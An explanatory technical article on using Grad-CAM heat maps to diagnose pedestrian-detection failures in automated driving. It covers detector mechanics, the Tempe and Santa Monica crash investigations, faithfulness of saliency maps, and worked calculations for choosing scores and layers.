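# Grad-CAM heat maps for diagnosing pedestrian detection failures in self-driving cars

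## What a pedestrian detector does and what a heat map is meant to show

Gradient-weighted class activation mapping, or Grad-CAM, is a method for showing which parts of an image raised a chosen output of a neural network. It produces a heat map, often called a saliency map in the literature, which is a coloured overlay that scores each region of the image by its supposed importance to that output. Grad-CAM's inventors built it in 2016 mainly for networks that classify whole photographs. Engineers working on driver assistance and automated driving now also apply it to pedestrian detectors, the networks that find people in images from a car's cameras.

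They want it because a detector outputs only rectangles, each with a label and a number. *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (Florez-Zela, 2026) points out that a rectangle does not show the image evidence behind it. When the detector misses someone in the road, there may be no rectangle at all. A heat map seems to show the missing evidence, but judging whether it does requires a rough understanding of how the detector turns a camera image into rectangles.

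### From a camera frame to a set of boxes

Most pedestrian detectors are convolutional neural networks. A convolutional layer slides many small filters across its input. Each filter is a grid of numbers set during training, and it gives a high value wherever the input resembles the pattern those numbers encode. The values from one filter, laid out by position, form a feature map. Each deeper layer takes the feature maps of earlier layers as its input, so filters in early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, while filters in deeper layers respond to larger shapes such as a wheel, a leg or the outline of a head and shoulders. Feature maps usually shrink with depth, so one cell of a deep map covers a sizeable block of pixels in the camera image.

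Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, built a deliberately simple detector whose steps are easy to follow. Its backbone, the layers that turn a street photograph into feature maps, starts as a network already trained to classify ordinary pictures. Three small output branches use those maps to give, for every position, a score for a pedestrian being centred there, an estimate of the pedestrian's height, and a small correction to the position. Together these numbers define a candidate box with a confidence score.

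The original YOLO detector, introduced in *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015), divides the image into a seven-by-seven grid, and each cell proposes two boxes, 98 in all. Each box gets a score that reflects whether it contains any object and how well it fits, and each cell gets a probability for each class. Multiplying the box's score by the cell's probability for "person" gives the confidence that a person is in that box. Engineers call a separate score for whether a box contains any object "objectness". If a detector has one, a heat map could explain either the objectness score or the class score, and the two may depend on different pixels. YOLO is a single-stage detector, which means it goes from pixels to boxes in one pass. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions likely to hold an object and then classify each region. *Explaining What Machines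 See* (Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad, 2025) describes two-stage detectors as typically more accurate and needing more computation.

However the detector generates its candidates, they far outnumber the people in the street, so two steps reduce them. The confidence threshold discards every candidate whose score is too low. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) then removes duplicates. It keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats the process with the remaining boxes. In a toy example from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026), a textbook written largely by an AI model, a small network searching a scene with two drawn faces produced 60 boxes above the threshold, and NMS reduced them to two. The rest of the car's software normally receives only the boxes that survive both steps, called the accepted boxes.

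Both steps discard information. When Birchfield ran a ready-made Faster R-CNN on a household photograph with a threshold of 0.7, it returned four correct boxes. A lower threshold added more candidates, including a "couch" and a "bed" that each scored about 0.54 and covered most of the picture. NMS can also delete a correct box if two people walk so close together that their boxes overlap heavily. A pedestrian can therefore be missed because no candidate formed, because the candidate scored too low, or because a neighbour's box displaced it, and the list of accepted boxes doesn't show which of these happened.

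### When a box counts as right, and three ways of being wrong

To count errors, evaluators compare the accepted boxes with boxes people have drawn around the real pedestrians. The two rarely match exactly, so evaluators allow some mismatch, usually measured by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that do not overlap have an IoU of 0.

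Suppose a pedestrian's true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the detector returns a box of the same size shifted 10 pixels to the right. The boxes share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, which gives an IoU of 0.6. With a shift of 20 pixels, the shared area drops to 2,000, the total rises to 6,000, and the IoU is 0.33. Feifel and colleagues require an IoU above 0.5 for a match, and a cut-off at or near that value is common. By this rule, the box shifted by 10 pixels matches the pedestrian, but the one shifted by 20 pixels does not. The failed match counts as two errors because both the pedestrian and the box are left unmatched.

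Three kinds of error follow from this bookkeeping.

A missed pedestrian, or false negative, is a real person with no accepted matching box. For example, if a man steps out between two parked vans at dusk, the detector might return nothing for him, or only a candidate box that scores just below the threshold.

A false detection, or false positive, is an accepted box with no matching real object. For example, the detector might put a "person" box on a wet bollard, causing the car to brake.

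In a wrong-class error, the detector draws a box around a real object but gives it the wrong label. For example, the box might closely fit a woman wheeling her bicycle across the road but carry the label "cyclist".

*TIDE* (2020) introduced a general toolbox that sorts detection errors more finely, into six kinds: missed objects, boxes on background, wrong classes, badly placed boxes, boxes both badly placed and wrongly labelled, and duplicates. Simpler schemes can hide the wrong-class error. *LFA* (2026), a paper on monitoring detectors in automated driving while they run, pairs boxes only with real objects of the same class and treats every unpaired object as missed. Under that rule the woman with the bicycle is a missed pedestrian, although the detector outlined her correctly. Anyone working from a list of "missed pedestrians" should check which rule produced it, because missed and mislabelled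 pedestrians call for different heat maps.

An error label also describes the detector's output without identifying the cause of the error. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022), a study of why detectors miss objects, reports that most errors TIDE labels as bad placement come from failures in the part of the detector that assigns classes.

How often pedestrians are missed depends on the detector, the footage and the threshold. Florez-Zela ran YOLOv8s, a small general-purpose detector with no extra training on street scenes, on 6,000 labelled pedestrians from each of two sets of driving video, PIE and JAAD. He set the threshold at 0.001, low enough to let almost any candidate through. Even so, 1,614 of the pedestrians in PIE and 1,253 of those in JAAD had no box that matched at an IoU of 0.5. A third of the JAAD pedestrians with a matching box scored below about 0.16, so an ordinary threshold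 would have removed many of them too. A production system should do much better than an off-the-shelf model of this size. Still, in these tests the network produced a weak candidate for many of the pedestrians who would count as missed at an ordinary threshold.

Lowering the threshold recovers some of those people but also lets in more false boxes. Feifel and colleagues measured this trade-off for 44 trained detectors, looking only at clearly visible pedestrians within about 22 metres, the distance they calculate an automatic emergency brake needs at 30 km/h. With the threshold at 0.01, seven of the 44 still missed someone in this group, though never more than 0.29 per cent of it, or one person in 348. The paper also counts "ghost detections", which are false boxes unrelated to any pedestrian nearby. At the threshold that minimised nearby misses, the detector with the fewest ghost detections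 produced 0.48 per image, or roughly one every two frames. A given miss or false box therefore depends on both the network and the chosen threshold, and a heat map can only help explain the network's part.

### The question a heat map is supposed to answer

A heat map is meant to show which regions of an image raised a particular score, called the target score, which someone has to choose. The choice is easy with a classifier, which gives one score per class for the whole image. A detector gives scores for dozens or thousands of candidate boxes, sometimes including objectness scores, and each score can have its own map. A description of a detector's heat map is therefore incomplete unless it specifies both the box and the score.

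Grad-CAM grew out of an earlier method, the class activation map (CAM), which works only on certain classifiers. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced CAM for networks that average each of their last feature maps into a single number and compute each class score as a weighted sum of those numbers. Applying the same weights to the feature maps before averaging them gives a grid whose values add up to the class score. Many popular networks did not end this way, so the group had to replace their last layers and train the networks further on 1.3 million images, which in most cases lowered accuracy by one or two percentage points. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) takes the weights from gradients instead, which measure how strongly the target score responds to small changes in each feature map. This works on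 any convolutional network without new layers or retraining.

In Zhou's networks, the map is an exact breakdown of the score. In a general network, several more layers may lie between the feature maps and the score, and the Grad-CAM weights only approximate what those layers do. Selvaraju and colleagues also keep only the positive part of the result, so a region that pulled the score down does not appear on the map. The map is also coarse, with only 14 by 14 cells in the classifiers they used. Software then stretches it smoothly over the full image, which creates much of the shape of the soft glow around a pedestrian in a published figure.

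### Faithfulness and plausibility

Suppose a detector has come to depend on the stripes of zebra crossings because most of the pedestrians in its training pictures were on them. If the heat map for one correct detection highlights the pedestrian's head and torso, an engineer could wrongly conclude that the detector recognises people by their shape. The detector would then miss a person crossing in the middle of a block, because without the stripes the score falls below the threshold.

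That map was plausible but not faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. The paper is about language models, but the same distinction applies to images. A detector's heat map is plausible if its bright regions match what a person would look at or expect, and faithful to the degree that they mark what the network relied on.

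A map can have either property without the other. A faithful map of the same detection would have highlighted the stripes under the woman's feet. Many people would have thought it was a bad map, even though it was the one that would have exposed the problem. It would not have proved a fault by itself, because some dependence on the surroundings helps a detector. Redmon and colleagues count it as a strength of YOLO that the network processes the entire image and so picks up context. They report that it mistook background for objects less than half as often as Fast R-CNN, which classified each region with less of its surroundings. Dependence on the crossing becomes dangerous when the detector cannot detect a pedestrian without it.

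Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge by eye whether a heat map is faithful, since anyone who already knew how the model reached its output would not need the explanation. They treat the map as a claim about which parts of the input mattered, which one can test by erasing those parts and checking whether the output changes. In the example, painting over the stripes and running the detector again would have been enough to test the map. They also warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because it gives people a reason to stop investigating.

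Selvaraju and colleagues measured something close to faithfulness and plausibility, using ordinary photographs, not driving scenes. For faithfulness, they covered patches of each image one at a time, recorded how much the class score changed, and compared the result with the Grad-CAM map. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation averaged 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.208 for CAM. For plausibility, they took a network that answers questions about pictures and compared its maps with records of where people looked when answering the same questions. The correlation was 0.136. Because the two tests used different networks and tasks, their results can't be compared to judge whether the maps are more faithful or more plausible. The faithfulness result matters more here. It supports the paper's claim that Grad-CAM is more faithful than earlier methods, but with a correlation of about 0.25, many maps could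 still mark the wrong region.

The check is cleaner when the experimenter plants the cue. Birchfield added a small white square to the corner of every car picture in a training set of cats and cars. The trained network was right on 98 per cent of test pictures with the square and 63 per cent of those without it, so it had clearly learned to use the square. The brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the square on every picture that had one. On pictures without the square, the brightest point still fell in that empty corner 92 per cent of the time. This was a classroom exercise with tiny images and one obvious cue, whereas in a street scene the crossing, the kerb, the shadow and the person all appear together. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to be faithful on every input, and prefer to ask whether it is faithful enough for a given model, task and kind of input.

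## Deciding whether a heat map can answer the question

A car can hit a pedestrian even if its detector found them. The software also has to label the person, track them from frame to frame, predict where they will go and choose what the car should do, and a fault at any of these steps can cause a collision. A heat map over a camera image is relevant only to finding and labelling the person, so a diagnosis starts with the vehicle's logs.

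### Placing the failure

Suppose a car failed to brake for a man crossing the road at night. Engineers can use the recorded data to trace, step by step, how the software handled him.

Engineers first look for the pedestrian in the raw camera images and in the laser and radar returns. If a parked van hid the pedestrian or glare washed out the picture, the network had nothing to detect. If the pedestrian is visible, they check the detector's output for the same frames, ideally including candidates below the confidence threshold. A missing box points to a detection failure, and a box with the wrong label points to a classification failure. A heat map may help with either.

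The later steps usually work from boxes and positions, not pixels. Tracking links the boxes across frames into one moving object with a speed and a direction. If tracking fails, the log may show the man as three different objects within a second, none with any earlier positions. Prediction extends his track into the future. If the track is correct but the predicted path keeps him on the kerb, prediction has failed. Planning sets the car's speed and steering. If the log shows a correct prediction that he would cross, followed by late braking, the fault is in planning.

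The earliest fault in this order may not have caused the collision, because a tracker can often keep following a pedestrian through a few frames in which the detector misses him. Engineers who can replay the log can check by substituting the correct output at one step and rerunning the steps after it. If the car still fails to brake with the correct label, a heat map of the wrong label would explain the labeling error but not the collision.

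### Tempe: a label that kept changing

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car run by Uber's self-driving unit struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, outside a crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's logs. The reconstruction refers throughout to LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. The main changes in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) are listed below.

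| Seconds before impact | Sensor and label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar: vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | LiDAR: other (unknown object) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | LiDAR: vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | LiDAR: vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | LiDAR: switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | LiDAR: bicycle | Standing still |
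| 2.5 | LiDAR: bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | LiDAR: other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | LiDAR: bicycle | In the car's lane and fully in its path |

The car detected Herzberg more than five seconds before it hit her, but it never labelled her a pedestrian. The changing labels also impaired its prediction of her path. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her tracking history, including the evidence that she was moving across the road. It treated anything labelled "other" as stationary. When an object kept the label "vehicle" or "bicycle" for another reading, the software predicted that it would follow the traffic in its lane. The software could predict that an object would cross away from a crosswalk only if it kept labelling that object a pedestrian.

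The NTSB's figures allow a rough check of how much the wrong label alone mattered. The label became "bicycle" 2.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44.6 mph and was about 48 metres from the point of collision. The software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, and it limited how quickly the braking could build up. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop, ignoring any delay in the brakes. If the software had predicted then that the "bicycle" was crossing the road, the car could just barely have stopped in time, even with the wrong label.

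The car's planning software then removed any remaining chance of avoiding the pedestrian. When the software recognised the danger, 1.2 seconds before impact, avoiding her would have required harder braking than it allowed. It then waited one second under a rule Uber had added to prevent violent reactions to false alarms. After that, it sounded an alert and began slowing gradually, because it was not designed to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. The operator, who was supposed to step in, had been looking down towards her phone. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, and listed Uber's weak safety management among the contributing factors.

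A camera heat map would have explained very little of this. Uber's system combined cameras, radar and LiDAR, but the timeline lists radar or LiDAR as the source of every label. In the recording from the system's forward camera, Herzberg becomes visible only about two seconds before impact, after the label had changed several times. A heat map for the LiDAR classifier might have addressed the narrower question of why it classified the returns from a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle at one moment and an unknown object at the next.

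Uber later changed the software so that an object keeps its tracking history when its label changes. The company told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact (Fortune, 2019). This claim comes from Uber itself and covers many changes at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of better labelling.

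### Santa Monica: a child the car reportedly saw at once

On 23 January 2026 a driverless Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to NTSB's preliminary video-based account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she got out of a car in a queue of stopped cars and crossed quickly in front of it, behind a large SUV. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. It braked but hit her near its front right headlight. She reported minor injuries.

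Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), posted on 28 January according to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026), says that the company's system detected the child as soon as she began to emerge from behind the SUV, and that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo also says that, according to its own peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. That comparison takes the situation as given, so it does not show whether a careful driver would have passed the school queue more slowly.

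If Waymo's account is right, detection worked, and a heat map of the child's box could not explain the collision. The open questions would be about planning: how fast the car should drive past stopped vehicles outside a school, and how much it should allow for children it cannot yet detect. The NTSB's preliminary account confirms the braking but does not give the time of detection or the speed at impact.

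The exact moment when braking begins matters a great deal. If the car braked steadily at 7 metres per second squared, from 17 mph to 6 mph at contact, then starting to brake a tenth of a second later would have raised the impact speed to about 9.5 mph. Engineers with the logs could compare the first frame in which a person can make out the child with the first frame in which the detector returned an accepted box. A gap between the two would again make detection a possible cause, and a heat map for the frames in between could then be useful.

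The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation on 28 January. Its opening file, *ODI Resume* (2026), focuses on whether the car was appropriately cautious so close to a school, whether it kept to speed limits, and how Waymo responded after the impact. NHTSA later asked Waymo for video alongside synchronised renderings of the car's planned paths and other road users' predicted trajectories, and for documents on how its cars detect and classify children. Where a decision could not be explained from video, NHTSA asked for extra views of whatever in perception or planning had influenced that decision. The public copy of Waymo's reply contains the questions without readable answers.

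No outcome of the investigation has been reported. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, a Reuters article of 9 November 2026 carried by The Straits Times, mentions the January inquiry only in passing while reporting a separate one into how the cars behave around school buses.

The public record of how each car perceived the pedestrian contains no heat maps. For Tempe, the NTSB built its timeline from logged labels, predicted paths and video. For Santa Monica, NHTSA asked for extra views of perception, which could include a heat map, but its published questions about the incident, the software and the causes do not mention one. The companies may still use heat maps internally.

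### Which parts of a driving system Grad-CAM can reach

Grad-CAM needs a score to explain, a layer whose cells still correspond to places in the input, and an unbroken chain of differentiable calculations between the two so that gradients can pass from the score to the layer. A convolutional camera detector normally provides all three. Grad-CAM can't explain a fault in Uber's rule for discarding tracking history, because a hand-written rule has no feature maps and passes on no gradient. Engineers find such faults by reading the code and the logs.

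#### LiDAR networks

A camera returns a full grid of pixels, but a LiDAR sensor returns a cloud of points in mostly empty space, so Grad-CAM has to be adapted for LiDAR data. An adaptation published in 2022 and developed on KITTI, a public driving dataset, uses a network that sorts the points into small three-dimensional cells and stacks each column of cells into a flat grid seen from above. Ordinary two-dimensional convolutions can process that grid, and the resulting heat map marks patches of ground around the car. Flattening the columns loses detail about height, so the map cannot separate a pedestrian's legs from their head.

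The developers also had to change the target score. They added up the class scores of all grid cells whose objectness passed a threshold, which produces a single map covering all the pedestrians in the scene. An engineer investigating one person would need to sum only the scores of the cells that predicted that person's box.

The first maps also showed strong signals in areas with no laser returns. The developers traced these to the network's feature maps and replaced its convolutions with a type designed for sparse data. That cleaned up the maps but meant retraining the whole network. Retraining is reasonable for research, but it doesn't help diagnose a collision, because the clean map describes a different network from the one in the car. The developers also judged their maps by eye and chose the layer that gave the best-looking results, which favours maps that look plausible over maps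 that accurately reflect how the network made its decision.

#### Several cameras, or cameras combined with LiDAR

Many driving systems feed several cameras into one model, which merges their features into a single top-down view of the surroundings. Each pedestrian's score therefore has a separate heat map for each camera. Plotting software commonly scales each map's colours to that map's own lowest and highest values, so the map for a rear camera that contributed almost nothing can look as bright as the map for the front camera that supplied nearly all the evidence. The engineer can prevent this by plotting every map on the same scale.

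When a model also uses LiDAR, the score may not depend on the cameras at all. *PRIMEDrive-CoT* (Mandalika, V and Nambiar, 2025) presents a driving model that takes six camera views and LiDAR, and was trained and tested on simulated traffic. The paper overlays Grad-CAM maps on the camera images and offers them as a way for people to verify the model's decisions. It describes a detector that fuses camera and LiDAR features, but when the group removed the camera images, detection accuracy stayed at exactly 89.39 per cent and no other detection measure changed. The paper concludes that the model uses the camera images only for verification, not for prediction.

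These two uses conflict. If a detection score does not depend on the camera images, its gradient with respect to the camera network's feature maps is zero, and Grad-CAM gives a blank map. The coloured overlays must therefore have been computed for some other output, which the paper's description of them does not specify. The highlighted pedestrians are no evidence that the detector used the cameras to find them. Before drawing a map for one sensor in any fused model, an engineer can guard against this mistake by blanking that sensor's input and checking whether the score changes.

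#### Transformers

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and represents each patch by a list of numbers called a token. Its attention layers then update each token with information from all the others. To apply Grad-CAM, an engineer arranges one layer's tokens in a grid that matches the layout of the patches and treats each position in the lists as a channel. The result is much like a set of feature maps.

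Some transformer classifiers compute their score from one extra token that doesn't correspond to any image patch. In these models, the patch tokens no longer affect the score after the last attention layer, so a map taken there is blank. The engineer has to use an earlier layer.

Mixing between tokens is a harder problem. After several attention layers, the token at the pedestrian's position may carry information about the crossing, while a token from an empty stretch of road may carry information about the pedestrian. Grad-CAM can show that a token mattered, but the token's information may come from pixels elsewhere in the image. Deep convolutional layers also mix neighbouring regions, but attention can mix regions across the whole image in a single step. Many transformer detectors begin with a convolutional network, and a map taken from that part suffers less from mixing. But the map is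 a cruder approximation, because Grad-CAM's averaged gradients are then used to approximate the effect of everything the transformer does afterwards.

#### End-to-end driving models

An end-to-end model is trained as a whole to turn sensor data into a driving decision, and it may never output a box for a pedestrian. An engineer can still choose a target score if the decision is a category. For instance, Mandalika and colleagues built a model that chooses among speed decisions, including braking.

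A map for the "brake" score shows which regions pushed the model towards braking, but a pedestrian, a red light or the car ahead can all raise that score. Some end-to-end models also have a side output that detects pedestrians. A map for that output shows which regions contributed to the detection, but not whether the detection affected the driving decision.

If the decision is a number, a standard Grad-CAM map can omit the region an engineer is looking for. Grad-CAM keeps only the regions that raised the number, and a pedestrian in the road should lower the planned speed, so a standard map for planned speed would tend to leave the pedestrian out when the model had responded correctly. Computing the map for the negative of the planned speed fixes this case.

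Grad-CAM is harder to apply to a planned path, because the path is a list of coordinates and the engineer has to pick one coordinate at one moment. The sign of a leftward shift is only a convention. Two pedestrians on opposite kerbs may shift the same coordinate in opposite directions, and a single Grad-CAM map would then show only one of them.

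## Computing a heat map for one detected pedestrian

Correct boxes are the easiest to explain. Suppose a camera detector has put an accepted "person" box on a woman at the kerb, and an engineer wants to know which parts of the frame raised the box's score. The engineer still has to choose an output, a layer and a way of combining gradients, and different choices can produce very different maps of the same box.

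### The calculation

Grad-CAM starts from a target score $y$ and one convolutional layer. Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the activation of that layer's channel $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$. The method of Selvaraju and colleagues then has six steps.

1. Run the detector on the frame and store the chosen layer's feature maps.
2. Pick the target score $y$ from among the detector's outputs.
3. Work backwards from $y$ to the chosen layer, which gives a gradient $\partial y/\partial A^k_{ij}$ for every channel and cell. A gradient of 0.4 means that a small rise in that activation would raise the score by 0.4 times as much.
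4. Average each channel's gradients over all $Z$ cells of the grid to get one weight per channel:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

5. Multiply each feature map by its weight, add the results, and set every negative total to zero, an operation known as ReLU:

$$L_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

6. Stretch the grid $L$ to the size of the camera image by interpolation and colour it.

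Selvaraju and colleagues added the ReLU because negative cells probably belong to other classes. Without it, their maps sometimes spread beyond the target class and located objects less accurately. The calculation takes little compute because it needs only one forward pass through the network and part of one backward pass.

### A worked example with four cells

A small invented example shows why step 4 causes most of the problems in detectors. A layer has two channels and a two-by-two grid of cells. Channel 1 responds to a pedestrian at the top left. Channel 2 responds to a poster at the bottom right, but the pedestrian's score is sensitive to channel 2 only at the top right, where that channel has no response.

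| Cell | Channel 1: activation, gradient | Channel 2: activation, gradient | Grad-CAM | Gradient times activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left (pedestrian) | 4, 0.4 | 0, 0 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Top right | 0, 0 | 0, 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right (poster) | 0, 0 | 6, 0 | 1.2 | 0 |

Channel 1's gradients average 0.4 / 4 = 0.1, and channel 2's average 0.8 / 4 = 0.2. Grad-CAM multiplies these averages by the channels' activations, which gives 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 at the pedestrian and 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 at the poster. The poster is therefore three times as bright as the pedestrian on the map, even though the gradient there is zero and a small change in the network's response to the poster would not change the score.

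Averaging the gradients discards their locations, so the formula applies the sensitivity at the top right to the whole channel, including the poster. If the engineer instead multiplies gradient by activation in each cell, without averaging, the pedestrian gets 1.6 and the poster gets 0.

Averaging the gradient over a feature map does no harm in the networks that CAM was designed for, because their class scores depend on the average of each feature map and the gradient is therefore the same in every cell. But a detector's score for one box depends mostly on the cells around that box, and averaging spreads this local sensitivity over the entire frame. *ODAM* (Zhao and Chan, 2023) shows this effect in a photograph of several people, where the Grad-CAM map for one detected person highlights all of them.

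### Tracing the box back to its outputs

NMS returns each accepted box as four coordinates, a label and a confidence. To compute gradients, the engineer has to know which of the network's raw outputs produced those numbers. NMS selects among candidates without changing their scores, so the engineer only needs to keep each candidate's index in the original list. Detection software often returns only the final boxes and turns off gradient recording to save memory, in which case the engineer has to modify it.

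*Explaining YOLO* (Kirchknopf, Slijepčević and colleagues, 2022) traces boxes back this way in a small YOLO detector trained partly on images from vehicles' front and rear cameras. The detector has two output branches, for objects of different sizes, and each branch produces 30 numbers at every grid position. That fits three candidate boxes with ten numbers each: four for the box's geometry, one for objectness and one for each of the five classes. An engineer who knows the branch, grid position and candidate box can identify which number is the person score. Computing a map took about half a second.

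The second stage of Faster R-CNN, the two-stage detector, pools the features inside one proposed region into a small fixed grid and computes the class score from that grid. The gradient of this score at the last backbone layer is therefore confined to the proposed region. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models*, found grid-like patterns in their Faster R-CNN maps and attributed them to the seven-by-seven pooling, so an engineer should not mistake such a pattern for something in the street. To investigate why the first stage proposed that region, the engineer needs a second map with the first stage's objectness score as the target.

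### Choosing the score

Selvaraju and colleagues compute the map from the class score before the softmax, the final step that turns a classifier's scores into probabilities adding up to one. After the softmax, the probability of "person" can rise just because the score for "cyclist" fell, so a map computed from that probability would mix the two effects. They note that any differentiable output can be used instead of the class score, and a detector has several.

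The class score and the objectness score give visibly different heat maps. Kirchknopf and colleagues computed both for a correctly detected person in Cityscapes, a public set of street scenes. The class map highlighted mostly people, including the detected one. The objectness map highlighted every region that might contain an object of any kind.

For a doubtful pedestrian, it is clearer to read off the objectness and the person probability and map the lower one than to map the final confidence, which in such detectors is the product of the two. Suppose the objectness is 0.3 and the person probability is 0.9, for a confidence of 0.27. If the detector converts each raw score to a probability with the usual S-shaped sigmoid function, the gradient of the confidence combines the gradients of the two raw scores, each weighted by how far its probability is from 1. The relative weights here are 0.7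 for objectness and 0.1 for the class, so the combined map is mainly an objectness map. Some newer detectors, including the YOLOv8 family, have no separate objectness, so the class score is the natural target.

A box coordinate can also be the target, which is useful if the detector found the pedestrian but placed the box too badly to count as a match. Zhao and Chan computed maps for the class score and for all four sides of the box. In the many examples they examined, the class score depended on the middle of the object and the coordinates on its full extent. The meaning of a bright region in a coordinate's map depends on how the detector encodes the box. In FCOS, the single-stage detector they mainly used, each coordinate is the distance from the predicting position out to one side of the box, so bright regions pushed that side outwards. If a detector instead outputs the horizontal position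 of the left edge, a larger number moves that edge inwards, and a standard map shows what made the box narrower.

*Explaining Bounding Boxes in Deep Object Detectors Using Post Hoc Methods* (Nogueira, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) tried to represent the whole box with one number, either the length or the slope of its diagonal, and counted how often the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the box on KITTI driving images. With a 50-layer backbone, the point fell inside in 39 per cent of cases using length and 22 per cent using slope. With a 101-layer backbone, the figures were 38 and 10 per cent. Even a detector trained only to place boxes, without classifying them, reached just 44 per cent using length. The network may rely on something outside the box, but maps that peak there more than half the time are hard to use. Mapping one side of the box at a time at least lets the engineer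 ask a specific question, such as why the box stopped at the pedestrian's knees.

### Choosing the layer

For classifiers, Selvaraju and colleagues recommend computing the map from the last convolutional layer. Its channels respond to parts of objects, and it still has a spatial grid, which the fully connected layers after it lose. In their tests, maps from shallower layers separated the classes less well.

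More than one layer in a detector could count as "the last layer". Many detectors follow the backbone with a feature pyramid, a set of layers that merges coarse and fine feature maps and passes the results to separate output branches for large, medium and small objects. Liu and colleagues used the last backbone layer for Faster R-CNN. For YOLOv5s they used the last convolutional layer of the whole model, so they first had to find which of its three branches had produced each box. The branches are separate at that depth, so picking the wrong one produces a blank map.

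The layer directly beneath a YOLO detector's outputs has a less obvious problem. In the network that Kirchknopf and colleagues used, the final step is a one-by-one convolution, meaning that each output is a weighted sum of the channel values at its own grid position and nowhere else. The gradient of one box's score is then zero in every cell except one, and in that cell it equals the convolution's weights $w_k$. Averaging over the grid gives $w_k/Z$, and step 5 applies these weights everywhere:

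$$L_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{1}{Z}\sum_k w_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

Apart from a constant offset and a change of scale, the sum in brackets is the raw score that the detector gives each position for that class and candidate shape. The heat map for one pedestrian is therefore a plot of the detector's scores across the frame, and it is identical for every other pedestrian in that frame detected by the same branch with the same candidate shape. This would explain why Kirchknopf and colleagues saw the class map highlight people in general and the objectness map highlight possible objects in general. The plot can be useful, but it doesn't show what raised this particular box's score.

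Multiplying cell by cell at the same layer fails in the opposite way, leaving a single highlighted cell. Moving back a few layers fixes both problems. Each three-by-three convolution between the chosen layer and the outputs widens the gradient by one cell on every side, so two of them give a patch of five by five cells. Moving back too far brings in channels that respond to edges and colours wherever they occur. No formula gives the right depth, so it is sensible to compute the map at two or three neighbouring layers and treat a highlight that appears at only one of them as weak evidence.

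A feature pyramid lets high-resolution feature maps from earlier backbone layers reach the outputs without passing through the deepest layer. The score of a small pedestrian may depend mostly on these maps, and a heat map computed at the deepest backbone layer leaves out any evidence that bypasses that layer.

### How small a pedestrian the map can resolve

A heat map can show no finer detail than the grid of the chosen layer. The grid's stride is the number of input pixels from one cell to the next. Suppose a camera with a focal length of 1,500 pixels delivers frames 1,920 pixels wide. An adult pedestrian about 28 metres away is then 90 pixels tall in the frame, and 30 pixels tall at the network's input if the detector shrinks the frame to 640 pixels wide.

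| Stride | Pedestrian's height in cells | Height of one cell in the original frame |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.75 | 24 pixels |
| 16 | 1.9 | 48 pixels |
| 32 | 0.94 | 96 pixels |

At stride 32 the whole pedestrian fits into less than one cell, which also covers some of the pavement, the kerb and anyone standing close by. A map from that layer therefore cannot show whether the detector relied on the woman's head, her legs or the pushchair beside her. At stride 8 she is about four cells tall and one or two wide, and her head takes up about half a cell.

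Interpolation makes the heat map look more detailed than it is. The usual linear method spreads a single bright cell at stride 32 into a smooth patch 192 pixels across, more than twice the pedestrian's height, so a glow around her does not show that the detector used the background.

Objects in road images are usually small. Nogueira and colleagues calculated that labelled objects in KITTI, most of which are cars, cover about 9,100 pixels on average, compared with 36,000 in Pascal VOC, a standard collection of everyday photographs.

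Running the detector on an enlarged frame or on a crop around the pedestrian gives more heat map cells per person, but it changes the input. The score may change, and a crop removes surroundings that the detector may have relied on. The engineer should at least check that the box and its confidence stay about the same.

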